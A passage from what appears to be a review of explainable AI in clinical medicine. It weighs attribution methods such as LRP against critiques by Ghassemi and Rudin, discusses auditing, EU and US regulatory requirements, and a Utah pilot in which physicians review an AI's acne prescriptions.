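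Such an experiment would need to be large. Only 48 of the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues collected showed whether a physician could resist wrong advice. At that rate, researchers would have to collect more than 3,000 decisions to get 200 informative ones. They could include more wrong predictions to save time, but physicians might then notice that the model was unreliable and stop trusting it for that reason.

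### The case against explaining single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't justify trust in a decision about one patient. They point out that a heatmap marks a part of the lung but doesn't show what the model found there, so the doctor assumes whatever would make medical sense. The doctor also can't tell whether the explanation is accurate for this patient, even if the method performs well on average. They recommend thorough testing on many patients as a more direct basis for trust, just as doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism they don't fully understand because trials have shown that the drugs work.

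All of this applies to LRP on text, where a high relevance for a creatinine value leaves the same gap. Later results from Jabbour and colleagues and from Jin and colleagues also fit the argument well.

Testing a model on many patients shows how often it is wrong but not which current patients it is wrong about, and doctors want explanations largely to catch those errors. Evidence attached to a single answer can help in principle, since CORA was right much more often when physicians found its citations supportive. But a physician can compare a citation with the answer and with outside knowledge, whereas an LRP highlight shows only which words the model used. Researchers have yet to establish that doctors can use these highlights to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

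Rudin raised a more fundamental objection in 2019. An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly, and disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

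This argument is strongest against methods that train a second model to imitate the first, such as the linear approximation of the diagnosis-coding network. LRP explains the original network, but it still compresses millions of operations into one number per word.

Rudin's alternative works best for data such as age, diagnoses and laboratory values, where each input is meaningful on its own. Text is harder, and both InfoCal and the linear model of German care needs did worse than the transformers in the same studies. A hospital should at least train the simple model first, so that it knows how much accuracy it would gain by using a model that needs explaining.

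Researchers can also accept Rudin's conclusion without fully acting on it. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites the preference for interpretable models, but its case for interpretability rests on SHAP. It presents the agreement between the SHAP rankings and what cardiologists know about heart tracings as reassuring, which is the kind of reassurance Ghassemi and colleagues warned about.

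### Uses that don't depend on one patient

Both objections are about a doctor relying on an explanation at the bedside. Developers can instead examine thousands of explanations before anyone uses the model, form a suspicion and test it by changing the input. An occasional wrong explanation wastes some of their time but doesn't mislead anyone about a patient.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the features that contribute most to true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Suppose a readmission model has raised 200 false alarms and 200 correct ones. If a template heading is among the five most relevant words in 80 of the false alarms but only 20 of the correct ones, the heading may be causing some of the errors. Auditors can test this by removing the heading, running the model again and counting how many false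 alarms disappear.

According to the checklist, the main contributors to right and wrong predictions may overlap. A shortcut that usually works, such as recognising a hospital with many sick patients, would rank highly in both groups. Comparing the groups wouldn't expose it, so auditors should also look for words that shouldn't influence the prediction. Averaging over all 400 notes also wouldn't remove a consistent fault in the attribution method, for example if CP-LRP regularly assigned too little relevance to negations.

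Auditors have advantages that the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues lacked. They can compare many cases, they know which shortcuts to look for, and they don't have a patient waiting. This makes auditing a more promising use of LRP than showing highlights to clinicians at the bedside, although nobody seems to have measured whether auditors find more faults with LRP than by studying the model's errors alone.

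Another reply to the critics is that patients are entitled to reasons. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that explainability has no universal definition. The term can easily obscure the difference between a doctor's reasons for a decision and an explanation of a model's score. A doctor who delays a discharge can justify the decision by the patient's fluid overload and blood pressure, regardless of what the model used.

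How a model produced a score matters when an organisation acts on the score itself. Suppose an insurer refuses home care because of a low score, and the explanation highlights "walks independently". The applicant will gather evidence about walking. If the score actually came from a template phrase, that evidence will not correct the error.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output, understand the system's limits and oversee it effectively. It doesn't require LRP, SHAP or any other particular method, an approach that *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes as technology-neutral. An attribution method may help a developer meet the requirement, but so may clear documentation and good test results.

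Article 13 of the Act contains the main transparency duties. Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. An explanation that makes doctors more likely to accept wrong predictions would work against that aim.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people whom certain decisions significantly and adversely affect the right to ask the organisation responsible for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses listed in an annex to the Act, including decisions on public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. It would probably apply to a public body that used a model to decide on care benefits, but it would not cover a diagnostic model that is high-risk only because it is a medical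 device.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for duties on the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for duties on AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so hospitals should check the timetable in force before planning around them.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the condition comes from the statute. According to the University of Michigan, the FDA also had guidance in place by 2023 urging developers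 to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

None of these provisions mentions faithfulness or sets a test for it. They arguably imply it, because an explanation that gives the wrong main elements is hardly meaningful, and nobody can review the basis for a recommendation using highlights that misstate it. But without a required test, a developer could present attractive highlights without ever running a deletion test on them, and a regulator might have no clear ground for objecting. A hospital that cares about faithfulness should require such a test in its vendor contract.

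### Trust built by checking results

Utah is trying a different way to establish trust, by having physicians check the AI's decisions. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026 on a state-approved pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

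Clinicians can judge a model by its record of serious errors without understanding its calculation. The record also lets them estimate an upper limit on the error rate, which they cannot do from sensible-looking highlights, however many they see. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. After 100 prescriptions without a serious error, a true rate above about 3% is unlikely, because it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. After 500, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

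The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. But a physician approving a prescription the AI has already written sees the AI's choice first, and this order made physicians more deferential in the study by Xu and colleagues. Having some reviewers choose a treatment before seeing the AI's would show how much this matters. Reviewing prescriptions without following patients could also miss some harms, since a cream that looks suitable can still cause a bad reaction weeks later.

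Staged review suits acne because the choices are few and mistakes are usually mild. A readmission model's predictions are more serious but in one respect easier to check, because the hospital learns within 30 days whether a patient has come back to it. But staff act on the predictions. If a high score leads a nurse to phone the patient every day and the patient stays well, the prediction will look like a false alarm even though it was useful. To avoid this, the hospital could first record the model's scores for a few months without showing them to anyone, then compare them with what happened.
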